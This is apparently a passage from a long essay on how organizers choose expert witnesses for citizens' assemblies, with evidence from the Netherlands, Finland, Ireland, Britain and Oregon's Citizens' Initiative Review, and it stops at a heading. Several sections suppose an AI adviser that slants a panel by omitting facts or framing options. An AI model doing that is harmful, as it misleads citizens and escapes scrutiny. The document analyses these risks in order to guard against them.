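The Netherlands tried participant selection on a national scale in 2025, in a citizens' assembly on how the Dutch could eat, use goods and travel in ways that are better for the climate. Two members of parliament followed it on parliament's behalf. Their final report, *Eindverslag van de rapporteurs Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat* (de Groot and Koekkoek, 2025), says organizers wrote to 70,000 people. About 4,000 volunteered, and a weighted lottery picked 175, who met seven times between January and September.

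*The Experts the People Want*, by Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, reports that assembly members decided "as much as possible" what information they received and which experts they invited. But *Het Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat*, an opinion article in Wynia's Week that is hostile to the assembly, claims that members chose from a list of experts whom officials had approved, and that the officials added a few critics only reluctantly. If that is true, officials still limited which experts members could consider, and how much choice members had depended on how long and varied the list was.

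One of the critics was the climate economist Richard Tol. His *Burgerberaad of boerenbedrog* describes two hour-long conversations with curious and courteous members, though he had the impression that some organizers didn't want him there. His main complaint concerns Marcel Crok, a journalist critical of some climate research. The organizers checked three of Crok's statements against "the facts" and published corrections. Tol says the draft correction on whether the benefits of European climate policy exceed its costs cited a study that supported Crok. After Crok pointed this out, the organizers dropped the study from the published version.

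That account comes from somebody who agrees with Crok, but it shows how organizers could influence members after the witnesses have spoken. If organizers check only the dissenters, members will learn to distrust only them. Correcting a witness's mistakes is reasonable if organizers check every witness by the same rules and print the witness's reply.

De Groot and Koekkoek judged the process transparent and orderly. Parliament had told them to assess the procedure, not the content, so their verdict doesn't establish whether the corrections were fair. Jacobs and colleagues set out to test whether the wider public trusts the expert information more when it knows that members chose the experts. An answer would be useful to organizers, but people could trust a panel more even if it were no more balanced.

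### How much experts change minds

In March 2021, researchers in Finland held an online mini-public on the country's COVID-19 restrictions to test whether an expert's field or place in the speaking order affects participants' opinions. Seventy people took part on both days, in two groups of 35. On Saturday, one group questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist, while the other questioned an epidemiologist and the doctor in charge of a city's pandemic response. On Sunday, the groups swapped experts. Participants wrote the questions in small groups, and experts had about two minutes for each answer.

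The researchers expected people to favour restrictions more after hearing the health experts and less after hearing the lawyer and the sociologist. They also expected whichever pair people heard first to have the stronger effect. Support for restrictions averaged 36 at the start, on a scale from 0 to 50, and rose slightly in both groups on both days. By Saturday evening, it had risen 0.66 points more among those who had heard the lawyer and the sociologist. This difference ran opposite to the prediction and was small enough to be chance. The researchers found no systematic effect of the experts' field or the order in which people heard them.

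In one exception, the second group leaned more toward binding orders over recommendations after hearing the health experts on Saturday, then moved back on Sunday after hearing the lawyer and the sociologist. This is only one question among several, so the result may be due to chance. It is also what one would expect if an expert's framing lasts only until someone with a different framing speaks. If the event had ended on Saturday, the group would have left leaning more toward binding orders.

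The experiment was too small to reliably detect modest effects. Starting scores had a standard deviation of 11.46, so with 35 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 7.7 points. The researchers compared how much people's scores changed, which is more sensitive, but they could easily have missed a lasting difference of one or two points. And because everybody had heard all four experts by Sunday evening, the researchers could not detect a slant that all four shared, or learn what happens when organizers leave an expert out.

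Nesta's *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* reports a larger test, in which the British innovation foundation ran 36 workshops on AI in public services with 280 people in 2026. Half of the workshops, chosen at random, included a question session with an independent expert. Participants' attitudes, such as their trust in public-sector AI and comfort with it, shifted by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale whether or not they had met the expert. Both groups also rated the quality of the discussion about equally, at 4.76 out of 5, which left little room for an expert to improve it.

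But every workshop watched the same nine animated videos, which Nesta had made with experts after researching what people would want to ask. Nesta acknowledges that the videos had already given participants expert input. So the test shows how little a live expert added to the videos, not what would happen without expert information. Any slant in the videos would have reached all 36 workshops, so comparing the two halves could not reveal it. Nesta also notes that it used one expert on one topic, that the test may have been too small to detect an effect, and that it didn't measure whether people ended up better informed.

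The Tanzanian gas experiment left open whether the discussion or the experts changed people's minds. Nesta's participants changed their minds without any live expert, which suggests that discussion may also have caused much of the change in Tanzania. This is only weak evidence, because the topics and countries are so different.

Experts also influence what people talk about, which is harder to see in a questionnaire. Müller, Kennedy and Maher, in *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, studied the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, whose 99 members discussed abortion, ageing, climate change and referendums. They collected more than 380,000 words of speech, including 64 expert presentations and 24 question sessions. They then used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, to estimate how much of each session concerned each topic.

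The more an expert spoke about a topic, the more it came up in later question sessions. When an expert spoke almost entirely about one topic, the model predicted that it would take up about half of a later session. Opening addresses and other agenda items had no such effect. Müller and colleagues conclude that experts structure the discussion without dominating it. They also found that topics raised by women came up less afterwards than topics raised by men, but this is less certain because women gave only 23 of the presentations.

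The transcripts of the question sessions include the experts' answers, so part of the overlap may come from experts returning to their own subjects. The assembly did not record the roundtable discussions where members drew up their questions. The study measured topics rather than opinions or votes, and a member may ask about a topic because the expert's claim sounded wrong.

In *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, Newig reviewed 92 empirical studies and found substantial evidence that experts influence both the discussion and the recommendations. He doesn't think this is bad in itself, since assembly members are supposed to learn from experts. But the influence can become undue when time is short, the subject is very technical, or organizers choose experts from a narrow range or without explaining how. Members may then defer to an expert's authority, or accept the expert's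 framing because they know no other. They were better able to judge for themselves when they had plenty of time, competing experts, neutral facilitators and some control over the process.

These results are compatible, because experts can decide what a group talks about without shifting its average opinion, especially if another expert soon challenges them. The Finnish participants had several of the protections Newig lists. They heard experts with different priorities, wrote their own questions and had trained facilitators, so any unfair influence from one expert was less likely to last. Newig's finding covers many other settings, including some where members had little time and a narrow set of experts.

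Neither experiment varied who chose the experts. Suppose Aldermouth's council invites four engineers who disagree about the repair but all regard the ambulance route as someone else's responsibility. Organizers could change the speaking order or drop the question session and find no effect on the result, but members would still hear nothing about the ambulances.

### What organizers disclose

Outsiders could look for such gaps if organizers published how they chose their witnesses. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, Salamon et al., 2022) examined the public reports of 23 British mini-publics on climate change, which heard 476 witnesses in total. No report described in detail how organizers found and selected the witnesses. Nineteen said who was responsible for choosing them, usually an oversight panel. The other four did not say how the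 witnesses were chosen.

The same reports carefully describe how organizers recruited the members of the public, with figures on age, gender, income and ethnicity. None gives such figures for the witnesses. All but one name the witnesses and their affiliations, but readers can't tell whom the organizers considered and rejected, or who declined. If a panel has no trade representative, the organizers may have decided to exclude trade, or the representatives they invited may not have replied.

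Scotland's Climate Assembly explained its process best, but even there it is unclear how the organizers picked particular experts. Members of its Evidence Group identified the witnesses, helped to design the assembly, gave evidence themselves and commented on the draft recommendations. They may have done all this fairly, but if they shared an assumption about climate policy, it could have influenced the assembly through any of these four roles, and they were also the people best placed to notice it.

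Aldermouth could publish a table listing every candidate witness, who suggested them, what view or experience they would bring, and whether they spoke, declined or were rejected. It might have to withhold some names for privacy, but the shopkeepers could still see that the organizers had invited nobody who knew about trade.

### When the witness is an AI system

An AI witness would appeal to organizers who have to approach 25 people to get seven witnesses, because it is available on Saturdays and doesn't withdraw the day before. It could plausibly explain the issue or advocate a position. It can't testify as a person affected, such as someone who has waited for an ambulance, because it has no such experience and can at most report what others have said. Several of the checks on human witnesses also work only because the witnesses are human.

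One check on expert witnesses is reputation. An engineer who misleads Aldermouth may lose clients and the respect of colleagues if they find out. This check is weaker than it sounds, since the Scottish witnesses complained that giving bad evidence had no consequences. Concern for reputation can also bias testimony. Some witnesses said that the industry representatives would never depart from their industry's line, and those representatives saw themselves as answerable to investors. An AI witness has no career to lose, so this check barely applies to it. Its developer has a reputation, but one missing fact about a bridge is unlikely to damage it. Organizers could restore some accountability by publishing every answer and refusing to use the system again after serious errors, though by then the developer may have replaced the model.

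Limits on speaking time are easier to preserve. A human witness might get 15 minutes, and an AI witness that speaks to the whole room can have the same limit. But if all 50 members of a mini-public can also consult the AI on their phones for ten minutes each, it gets more than eight hours of conversation, while a human witness on the other side still gets 15 minutes. A time limit also forces every witness to leave things out, so it does more to limit how much they say than to prevent omissions.

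Disclosing interests works only partly for AI witnesses. When a wind company's employee praised wind farms, Scottish jurors could see what he stood to gain. Organizers can say who built an AI witness, who paid for it and what instructions it received. This would reveal that a firm with a stake in the bridge contract had supplied the system, but not that the training data had given it a slant, which even the developer may not know about. Members who read that the system has no financial interest in the bridge might trust it too much.

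Rival witnesses in the same room can also check each other's claims. If the shopkeeper says that trade will collapse, the cyclist can answer him while everybody is listening. The same check works on an AI witness if it speaks only in the plenary session and its opponents have time to reply, but not when it talks to one member alone, because no opponent hears what it said. Even in the plenary, a volunteer may struggle to answer a system that can cite a dozen studies in a minute. Requiring witnesses to submit their main sources a week ahead would help, provided that organizers enforce the rule better than the Scottish ones could.

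Using one AI system in many places brings a further risk. Of the 476 witnesses in the 23 British climate mini-publics, only 45 gave evidence to more than one, and three appeared at five or six. Any one expert's bias therefore affected few of the results. One AI model could be used in all 23 with the same slant, and anybody who compared the results might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

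Organizers would probably use an AI system as the explainer, since a system that belongs to neither camp looks like the neutral expert they struggle to recruit. In Scotland, the explainer was the one witness nobody cross-examined. Aldermouth could let the shopkeepers and the cyclists each question the AI explainer for ten minutes in front of the members before any member consults it alone.

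## Pro-and-con voter pamphlets and Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

Members of a mini-public can question a witness, but voters in a referendum usually have to rely on what arrives in the mail, which in Oregon is a pamphlet. Under the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 251 — Voters’ Pamphlet* (2025), the secretary of state mails it to every address at least 20 days before an election. For each ballot measure, the pamphlet combines text that must be neutral with arguments that campaigners write as they please. In some years it has also carried a page written by about two dozen citizens who had studied the measure for several days, through a procedure called the Citizens' Initiative Review (CIR).

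### What Oregon prints about a measure

Suppose Aldermouth used Oregon's rules for a town-wide vote on closing its bridge. Voters could receive the full text of the proposal and five other items.

| Part | Who writes it | Length | Who can challenge it before printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot title | The attorney general's office or the legislature | A 15-word caption, two 25-word results and a 125-word summary | Dissatisfied voters, in the state supreme court |
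| Financial estimate | Four state officials and a local finance expert | Up to 500 words for an optional explanation | Anyone, but only over the procedure |
| Explanatory statement | Five citizens | Up to 500 words | Anyone, at a hearing and then in the supreme court |
| Arguments for and against | Anyone who pays or collects signatures | Up to 325 words each | Officials, on narrow grounds such as obscenity |
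| Citizens' statement | A CIR panel | Up to 250 words for each part | Advocates comment on drafts, but the panel decides |

Like the ballot title, the financial estimate appears on the ballot itself, so it reaches even voters who never open the pamphlet. Under the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum*, anyone can ask the court for a new estimate if the committee broke the procedure, but not because its figure is wrong. If a measure requires more than $100,000 of new spending and names no source for the money, the pamphlet must include a warning about this in bold capitals. The warning is accurate, but it frames only spending measures this way, because the law requires no matching warning for a measure that cuts a tax without naming the services that would lose money.

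### Five citizens and 500 words

A five-member committee writes the explanatory statement, which must be "impartial, simple and understandable". The measure's chief petitioners, the people who launched it, choose two members. The secretary of state appoints two opponents of the measure, and these four choose the fifth. If they can't agree, the secretary of state chooses.

This is a small version of the opposed advisory board and has similar strengths. But the two opponents might not be the best people to speak for their side. Supporters choose their own representatives, while an official chooses the opponents' representatives, probably because a measure's opponents have no official organization when the work begins. Some issues also need more than two sides represented, and someone who wants a third option, such as a weight limit, gets a seat only if one of the two camps offers one.

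Three votes are enough to approve the text, so the supporters and the fifth member can outvote the opponents. The pamphlet then notes that a member dissents but doesn't give the reason. Voters in Aldermouth couldn't tell whether the dissenter objected to the punctuation or thought the committee had hidden the delay for ambulances.

The public can also object. The committee must file its statement at least 99 days before the election, and the secretary of state must hold a hearing by the 95th day. If both happen on their deadlines, people have four days to find what is missing. The committee can revise its text until the 90th day. Anyone still dissatisfied then has five days to ask the supreme court for a different statement, if someone offered suggestions at the hearing. The court can certify a new text, which goes into the pamphlet.

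Few safeguards for public information are this strong, because an outsider can get the wording changed before anybody votes. Review works here because the statement is only 500 words long and everyone receives the same text. But an objector has to know about the omission by midsummer, and if a paramedic first mentions the ambulances in September, the statement will already be final.

### Arguments at $1,200 each

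Campaigners face far fewer restrictions. Anyone can file an argument of up to 325 words by paying $1,200 or collecting the signatures of 500 active voters who declare that they have read it and agree. The secretary of state must reject obscene, profane or defamatory language, incitement to hatred or violence, and anything that is illegal to send by mail, but falsehood is not a ground for rejection. A supporter could therefore write in the pamphlet that closing the bridge would not delay ambulances at all, even if that were false.

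Under the manual attached to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Temporary Administrative Order* (2026), staff confirm that each argument names the right measure and the right side, and they remove endorsements that lack a signed consent form or a published quotation with its source and date. Each argument appears with the name of the person who filed it and any organization they represent, so voters can consider the author's interests. The author can also be sued for defamation.

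The law doesn't limit how many arguments one side can file. For $24,000, a campaign could buy 20 arguments, totaling 6,500 words, while a volunteer group on the other side pays for one argument of 325 words. Voters may count the 20 arguments as 20 independent reasons. A random number generator sets the order within each side, which keeps officials from favoring one supporter over another, but the arguments in favor always come first in every voter's pamphlet.

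Translation can also upset the balance. The state pays to translate the neutral parts of the pamphlet for an online edition, but people who file arguments must pay for their own translations. If only the supporters of closing the bridge can afford a Vietnamese translation, Vietnamese readers will see arguments from only one side, even if the English pamphlet is balanced. The manual advises against using machine translation, the cheapest remedy, for these submissions. AI translation would help poorer campaigns, but they would need someone to check it.

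An AI system could write 20 differently worded arguments in a minute, but Oregon would still require $1,200 or 500 signatures to place each one in the voter pamphlet. This limits the number of arguments, though crudely, because the fee burdens a poor campaign more than a rich one.

### Two other official booklets

Australia leaves almost all the explaining to the two sides. In October 2023, it held a referendum on adding an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice, to the constitution. Under the Referendum (Machinery Provisions) Act 1984, the members of parliament who had voted for the proposal could authorize a Yes case, and those who had voted against it could authorize a No case, each up to 2,000 words long. The Australian Electoral Commission mailed both cases to households with the text of the proposed change. It did not edit the cases or check their facts.

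Equal length prevents one side from buying more space, as it could in Oregon, but it does not prevent misleading selection. The No case quoted the constitutional lawyer Greg Craven calling the proposal "fatally flawed", although he supported a Yes vote and objected to this use of his words. The quotation was genuine, so checking its wording would not have revealed the problem.

The Australian rule also gives a side a printed case only if someone in parliament voted for that side. In 1967, no member voted against a proposal to count Aboriginal people in the population and let the national parliament make laws for them, so voters received only a Yes case. If every Aldermouth councillor favoured closing the bridge, the same rule would leave the shopkeepers without a page.

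Switzerland gives the government the main role. Under the Federal Act on Political Rights, the Federal Council, the seven-member national government, writes a short, objective explanation that also takes account of the views of significant minorities. The committee behind a popular initiative supplies its own arguments for the booklet, and the government may change or reject claims that are defamatory, plainly untrue or too long. This gives Swiss voters a check on facts that Australians and Oregonians lack, but the government that does the checking usually has its own position on the initiative.

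A vote in February 2016 exposed the weakness. The initiative aimed to end a tax disadvantage for married couples, and 50.8 percent of voters rejected it. The government had told them that the disadvantage affected about 80,000 two-income couples, but in 2018 it admitted that the number was about 454,000. The Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote in April 2019 because the error was serious and the result close. It had never annulled a national vote before. The sponsors later withdrew the initiative, so voters never decided on it with the correct figure.

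The initiative's supporters had a strong motive to challenge a number that was less than a fifth of the true figure. Presumably they missed the error because the government held the tax data. A motive to object is of little use without independent access to the facts. The same problem would arise if only an AI adviser could run the traffic model for Aldermouth's bridge. The court's remedy also depended on a fixed text that everyone could reread three years later. A chatbot built on an official booklet can give each voter a different answer and leave no common record.

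### How a CIR panel writes its page

The CIR adds something all these booklets lack, a neutral group that hears both sides and sorts the strong claims from the weak. Its organizers adapted the citizens' jury to ballot measures. According to Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, an unofficial trial in 2008 persuaded Oregon's legislature to authorize the first official panels in 2010. A 2011 law then made the procedure part of the state's elections.

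Six of the 11 seats on the commission that runs the reviews go to former panelists and two go to former moderators. On the recommendation of party leaders, the governor fills the other three with people who have served as the neutral fifth member of an explanatory committee. The commission chooses which measures to review, considering each measure's cost, whether it would change the constitution, and how much money the commission has.

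For each measure, the commission draws a panel of 18 to 24 voters from a random sample. It tries to make the panel match the electorate, first on where people live, then on party, voting history and age. Panelists receive pay and travel costs, which makes it easier for people who would lose wages to take part. Two moderators with experience in mediation run the sessions, which last three to five days.

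In August 2012, one panel of 24 studied a tax measure and another studied a measure to allow private casinos. Both followed the same timetable:

- On Monday, panelists learned about the procedure and the measure.
- On Tuesday, supporters and opponents presented their cases and answered each other.
- On Wednesday, panelists questioned witnesses they had chosen from a list that the organizers had drawn up with the advocates.
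- On Thursday, the advocates spoke again and the panel began to draft its findings.
- On Friday, panelists wrote arguments for and against, reviewed the whole statement and presented it to the press.

The procedure has the panel turn competing claims into statements it is willing to publish. On casinos, for example, the panel reported that the measure might create about 2,000 full-time jobs, but that tribal casinos and small businesses could lose some. A campaign leaflet would probably have included only the gains or only the losses. The panel also noted that economists disagreed about the long-term effects, and it listed the reasons of the 17 panelists who opposed the measure and of the minority who supported it.

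Under Oregon law, the panel can write up to 250 words each of key findings, arguments for the measure, arguments against it and further policy considerations. The policy considerations need the support of three quarters of the panelists. If no panelist supports the measure, or none opposes it, the page must include a statement to that effect. The secretary of state adds a notice that these are the citizens' opinions, not the state's.

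Before the panel files its statement, the advocates can comment on the drafts. Knobloch and colleagues say that more feedback of this kind helped protect the 2012 panels from groupthink. By law, however, advocates on both sides have a right to review the key findings, but each side has a right to review only the argument for its own position. The shopkeepers could improve the case against closing the bridge, but they would have no guaranteed chance to correct a false claim in the case for closing it, even though they would be the most likely to notice one. Organizers can easily fix this by showing every draft to everyone.

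The researchers found support in the testimony, the documents or the text of the measures for every key finding and policy consideration in the 2012 statements. One sentence on the social impact of casinos was garbled. This kind of check cannot show whether the statements left anything out.

Panelists saw little bias. Each panel had 24 members, and on most days none of them thought the moderators favored a side. The most who did was five, on the second day of the casino review, when three thought the moderators favored supporters and two thought they favored opponents. Four members of each panel also thought supporters had received more time on Tuesday, though the observing researchers did not. Social pressure was more evident. On the Thursday of the tax review, when drafting began, nine panelists reported feeling pressed at least occasionally to agree with something they were unsure about.

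### What readers learned

An online experiment in 2012 found that reading the Citizens' Initiative Review statements substantially increased knowledge. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) reported the largest test, which combined survey experiments on 13 panels held between 2010 and 2018 in Oregon, Arizona, California, Colorado and Massachusetts.

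In the last month before each election, the researchers randomly varied what voters read and then asked them true-or-false questions about the measure. They left out people who had already seen the official guide or the panel's page. In all, 10,872 voters judged 82 claims. Scores ran from −2 for a confident wrong answer to +2 for a confident right one.

Reading the page increased correct answers by about 10 percentage points and reduced wrong ones by about 8. The paper also describes the gain as a rise from 44 to about 60 percent, but the 10-point figure fits the 23 percent increase it also reports. The average effect on scores was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. The largest change was in the share of people who were both right and confident.

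The benefit varied by claim. The researchers had enough data to test 69 claims separately. Readers did significantly better on 33 of them and significantly worse on three, with no clear difference on the other 33. With so many tests, a few results will look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, 21 of the gains and none of the losses remained significant.

A fairer comparison is with the official guide, which voters would otherwise have read. On six of the measures, people who read only the citizens' page answered 50 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 44 percent for those who read only the official guide. On an overlapping set of five measures, people who read both got about 60 percent right, compared with 49 percent for the guide alone. The citizens' page therefore seems to work better as an addition to the official guide than as a replacement for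 it, although the figures are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of measures.

Gastil and colleagues estimate that just over 40 percent of Oregon voters seek out the page in a real election. If those readers' share of correct answers rises by 10 percentage points and nobody else's changes, the share across the electorate rises by about four points. That is a respectable gain from one week's work by 24 people, but the estimate is optimistic. Voters in an experiment may read more carefully than people at home and answer the questions before they have had time to forget.

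These results do not show whether the pages were balanced. If a panel omitted the ambulance delay and the researchers wrote their questions from the same evidence, readers could answer every question correctly without learning of the delay. The researchers are also not entirely outsiders, since John Gastil, who has led much of the research on citizen review panels, proposed them in a book in 2000. The random assignment makes the knowledge gains hard to dismiss, but replications by other teams would be valuable.

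### What happened to their votes

The clearest evidence on votes comes from the first official panel, in 2010. It studied Measure 73, which proposed longer minimum sentences for repeated sex crimes and jail for repeated drunk driving. *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making* (Gastil, 2017) cites a September phone survey that put support for the measure at between 67 and 73 percent. The panel opposed it 21 to 3, after hearing about possible consequences that even the measure's supporters had not fully considered.

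In an online experiment, reading the panel's page doubled the number of voters who at least leaned against the measure. In a separate phone survey, people who had read the page were also more likely to oppose the measure. The phone survey is weaker evidence, because people who choose to read the page may differ from those who don't. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) describes some of its findings as mixed. The measure passed anyway, and nobody knows how many votes the page changed, since no survey established exactly how many Oregonians read it.

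The page for Measure 73 is also the only one of the 13 that produced no average gain in knowledge in the 2023 analysis, although the 2018 article reported that it did influence what readers knew. Different ways of scoring the answers might explain the conflict. A page could also change votes without teaching much, since a busy reader who sees that 21 of 24 ordinary citizens turned against a measure may reasonably follow them without studying their reasons.

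Deferring in this way makes sense if the panel heard fair evidence, but otherwise readers adopt the panel's mistake without the information they would need to notice it. A gain in knowledge is therefore better evidence than a change in votes that a page informed people. Gastil doubts that anyone could independently establish whether following a panel improved a vote.

### Readers who distrust the page

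About two thirds of the people who read the 2012 statements found them helpful in deciding how to vote. Some of the others may have already made up their minds, and some may have thought the page was biased. For example, a supporter of private casinos would have read in the pamphlet that 17 of 24 panelists opposed them, but could not tell whether the opponents had better arguments or just a better speaker.

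In the 2023 analysis, Democrats and Republicans learned about equally from the pages, which suggests that suspicion did not follow party lines. The researchers looked more closely at 18 claims from the 2014 Oregon and Colorado reviews of labels on genetically modified food. Among people who had not read the page, Democrats were more accurate than Republicans on three of these claims. On one of the three, Republicans gained more than Democrats from reading the page, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that members of either party learned only what suited them.

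People with more confidence in ordinary citizens' ability to discuss problems learned more from the page, but the effect was modest. This is encouraging because it means sceptics can still learn, but it doesn't show that they thought the page was fair. Someone can remember that tribal casinos might lose business and still believe that the panel listened too much to the tribes.

### A procedure on hold

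Oregon still has the CIR in its laws but does not use it. The secretary of state's manual for the 2026 elections lists the commission as on hiatus as of 2018. Gastil wrote in December 2017 that the process had run in every even-numbered year since 2010, which puts the commission's last panels in 2016. The panels that researchers studied continued until 2018, including one on a Portland-area housing measure, but the commission is responsible only for statewide measures.

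Money may be the reason. Four months before each general election, the commission must decide whether it has enough money to do all its work and pay for printing. If it doesn't, the law forbids it to convene any panel that year. The commission also can't take money from political committees, corporate or union treasuries, or anyone it suspects of passing on their funds, and it must publish the names of people who give more than $100 in a year. These rules make it hard for a campaign to buy influence over a panel, but they also exclude many of the organizations that care enough about ballot measures to donate.

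In 2023, a state representative introduced *House Bill 2125* in the Oregon Legislature, which would have abolished the commission and the financial estimates for state measures. The sections it would have repealed are still in force. The 2026 manual gives an August 25 deadline for a citizens' statement, but voters will probably not receive one in November because the commission is on hiatus.

### If the panel asks an AI adviser

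The CIR is attractive for a town worried about a slanted AI adviser because it produces one short statement that everyone can read. If Aldermouth's 30,000 voters each asked a chatbot about the bridge, nobody could read all the conversations. In a CIR, 24 of them could spend a week testing the competing claims, including any from an AI system, and write at most 1,000 words for everyone else. The shopkeepers, the cyclists and the local newspaper could read the statement in five minutes and argue about each sentence.

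The length limit means an adviser gains little by flooding the discussion with arguments, since only a handful can fit on the page. The adviser also can't adapt its case to each voter, because everyone reads the same text. But the limit doesn't protect against omission, because the panel has to leave out most of what it heard and a missing fact looks like ordinary editing.

All this depends on the panel filtering the testimony itself. Suppose Aldermouth can't afford a full week and shortens the review to two days, with an AI adviser to summarize the testimony, answer questions in the evening and turn the panel's notes into a draft. A shortage of money is probably what would lead a review to use such an adviser. Suppose also that the adviser's summary omits the four-minute delay for ambulances. By the second afternoon, panelists are working from the summary rather than from memory, so the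 delay is left out of their statement.

Advising the panel gives the adviser more influence than advising voters directly. It would need 12,000 conversations to mislead 12,000 readers individually, but through the panel it needs to mislead only 24 people. The panel's page also appears under the names of ordinary citizens, with no sign that a machine chose its contents, so readers who would have doubted a chatbot may trust the page.

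The adviser may not need to persuade a majority. Policy considerations require the support of 18 of the 24 panelists, so seven can keep one out. If the adviser convinces seven people that the ambulance figure is too uncertain to print, it won't appear in that part of the page. The other 17 could still put it in the key findings, for which Oregon law sets no such threshold, but they would have to realize that it was important enough to insist on.

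Aldermouth could let the panel use AI for narrower jobs. For example, panelists could search the transcript for a witness's exact words, as long as they heard the testimony in person and wrote the first draft themselves. If they put questions to an adviser, the organizers could give both sets of advocates every answer in time for them to reply. The published page could name the witness or document behind each finding and mark any finding that came only from the AI system.

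The advocates remain the best protection against omissions because they know what they told the panel. The woman who waited for an ambulance with her father would notice if the draft left out her account. Organizers should therefore let her and the other witnesses read the draft on the last morning, before the panel votes on it.

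## Deciding which positions count as sides

An Oregon ballot measure can only pass or fail, so a citizen panel knows it needs an argument for and an argument against. Most questions that mini-publics study are more open. Aldermouth could repair its bridge fully, close it to cars or impose a weight limit, and a resident might reasonably want to postpone the choice until someone has surveyed the foundations. If the timetable gives half an hour each to full repair and closure, whether it is balanced depends on whether the weight limit deserved a place, which can't be judged from the timetable.

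A side is a position that has its own advocate, witness or share of the briefing. Whoever lists the sides may influence the result more than anyone who argues for one of them. An AI adviser could easily end up making that list, because "what are the options?" sounds like a request for plain information.

### Four rules for admitting a side

Organizers could admit a position because many people hold it, experts support it, people affected by the decision hold it, or someone is willing to defend it. These rules work differently, as three questions from Aldermouth show.

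- Engineers have tested the bridge and agree that it can't safely carry 40-tonne lorries in its present state. In a survey, 30 percent of residents say that it can.
- Residents disagree about whether quiet streets matter more than quick journeys.
- Twelve people from the villages upriver drive across the bridge three times a week for kidney dialysis.

| Rule | Lorries (settled fact) | Quiet or speed (values) | Dialysis patients (small minority) |
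|---|---|---|---|
| Public support | Admits a false claim | Admits both main views | Misses them |
| Expert support | Admits only the correct answer | Gives little guidance | Finds them only if an expert has studied them |
| People affected | Admits hauliers who want the false claim to be true | Admits nearly everybody | Finds them if someone knows they exist |
| Anyone who will defend it | Admits a false claim | Admits both main views and some eccentric ones | Depends on a patient having the energy to come |

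A rule based on public support needs a threshold, say 10 percent of residents. Such a rule works well for the conflict over values, because both views have thousands of supporters. But twelve patients would fall below any threshold, and a survey of Aldermouth would miss them anyway because they live outside the town.

Experts can settle the question about lorries. They can also tell residents how many minutes drivers would lose if the bridge closed, but not how much those minutes matter compared with a quiet street. If most transport planners happen to prefer quiet streets, a briefing that included only the views they support would present their shared preference as a finding.

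Giving a side to everyone affected helps the patients, but it also helps a haulage firm that would lose money under a weight limit on the bridge. The firm deserves to be heard about its losses, but its interest in the answer is not evidence that the bridge is strong. Admitting any position that somebody will defend leaves the organizers the least discretion, but it favours people who have the time, money and good health to defend one.

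A sensible organizer would combine the rules, using experts for settled facts and surveys for values, and guaranteeing a hearing to people the decision would heavily affect. Someone then has to decide which rule applies to each question. Whether closure would hurt the shops is a factual question, but the evidence comes from one nearby town and is mixed. If the organizers call it settled, they exclude the view of either the shopkeepers or the cyclists, and if they call it a matter of opinion, members may ignore the little evidence there is. An AI adviser could slant the result without arguing for anything, just by describing the four-minute ambulance delay as a technical detail for engineers, when it also raises the question of how much risk the east bank should bear.

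### One side with two advocates

Even an agreed list of positions doesn't determine how much time each should get. Suppose Aldermouth divides an hour equally between two advocates, one for the full repair and one for closing the bridge to cars. The supporters of closure then say they are two groups, one that wants a bus across the bridge every ten minutes and one that wants a bus every fifteen. If every advocate still gets equal time, each speaks for 20 minutes, and closure gets two thirds of the hour. A side that splits into *m* advocates against a single opponent gets *m*/(*m* + 1) of the time, so four similar advocates would get four fifths.

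Advocates who share a cause gain when there are more of them. The opposite often happens in elections, where two similar candidates can split their supporters' votes and both lose.

The obvious fix is to group similar positions and give each group equal time. This works for the two bus timetables, but the weight limit is harder to place. Suppose the limit would cost £7 million, the full repair £14 million and closure £5 million.

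| How organizers group the positions | Full repair | Weight limit | Closure to cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each position separately | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| By whether cars can still cross | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| By whether the plan costs less than £10 million | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

Closure gets twice as much time under one reasonable grouping as under another. Supporters of closure would say the main issue is cars, and supporters of the full repair would say it is money. An organizer who picks either grouping partly decides what the debate is about.

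The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a more objective test for elections in 1987: candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with them. Aldermouth could ask residents to rank the positions and merge any clones. The weight limit would remain separate. Some residents rank it first, closure second and the full repair last, which puts closure between the two plans that let cars cross. Others rank the weight limit first, the full repair second and closure last, which puts the full repair between the two cheaper plans. Neither grouping in the table passes the test, and each position gets 20 minutes.

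If even one resident ranked the full repair between the two closure plans, which have different bus timetables, organizers could not merge those plans. Closure would then count as two of four sides and get 30 minutes instead of 20. To prevent this, organizers would have to ignore a few odd rankings, and their choice of how many to ignore would determine how much time closure gets. Software that groups residents by their opinions also depends on such choices, because someone must decide which statements residents rate and how many groups the program should find.

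Organizers could instead divide the time in proportion to public support. If 50 percent of residents favour the full repair, 38 percent closure and 12 percent the weight limit, the advocates would get 30, 23 and 7 minutes. Splitting a side into several would no longer gain it extra time, but the least familiar plan would get the least explanation, and the event would reinforce the opinions it was meant to examine.

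Another option is to divide the hour by subject, with ten minutes each for cost, ambulances, trade and so on, and let any advocate speak in each slot. An extra advocate then brings no extra time. But the duplication problem can recur in the list of subjects, because supporters of closure might ask for separate slots on air quality, noise and children's safety while their opponents get one slot on trade.

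Organizers can at least check how much their choice of grouping affects the time each position gets. In Aldermouth, closure would get between 15 and 30 minutes under the groupings in the table, so organizers could easily defend giving it 20 minutes but not 40. They should settle on a grouping before they ask an AI adviser for "a fuller range of options", because the adviser may return a dozen variants of one plan.

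### False balance and views excluded too early

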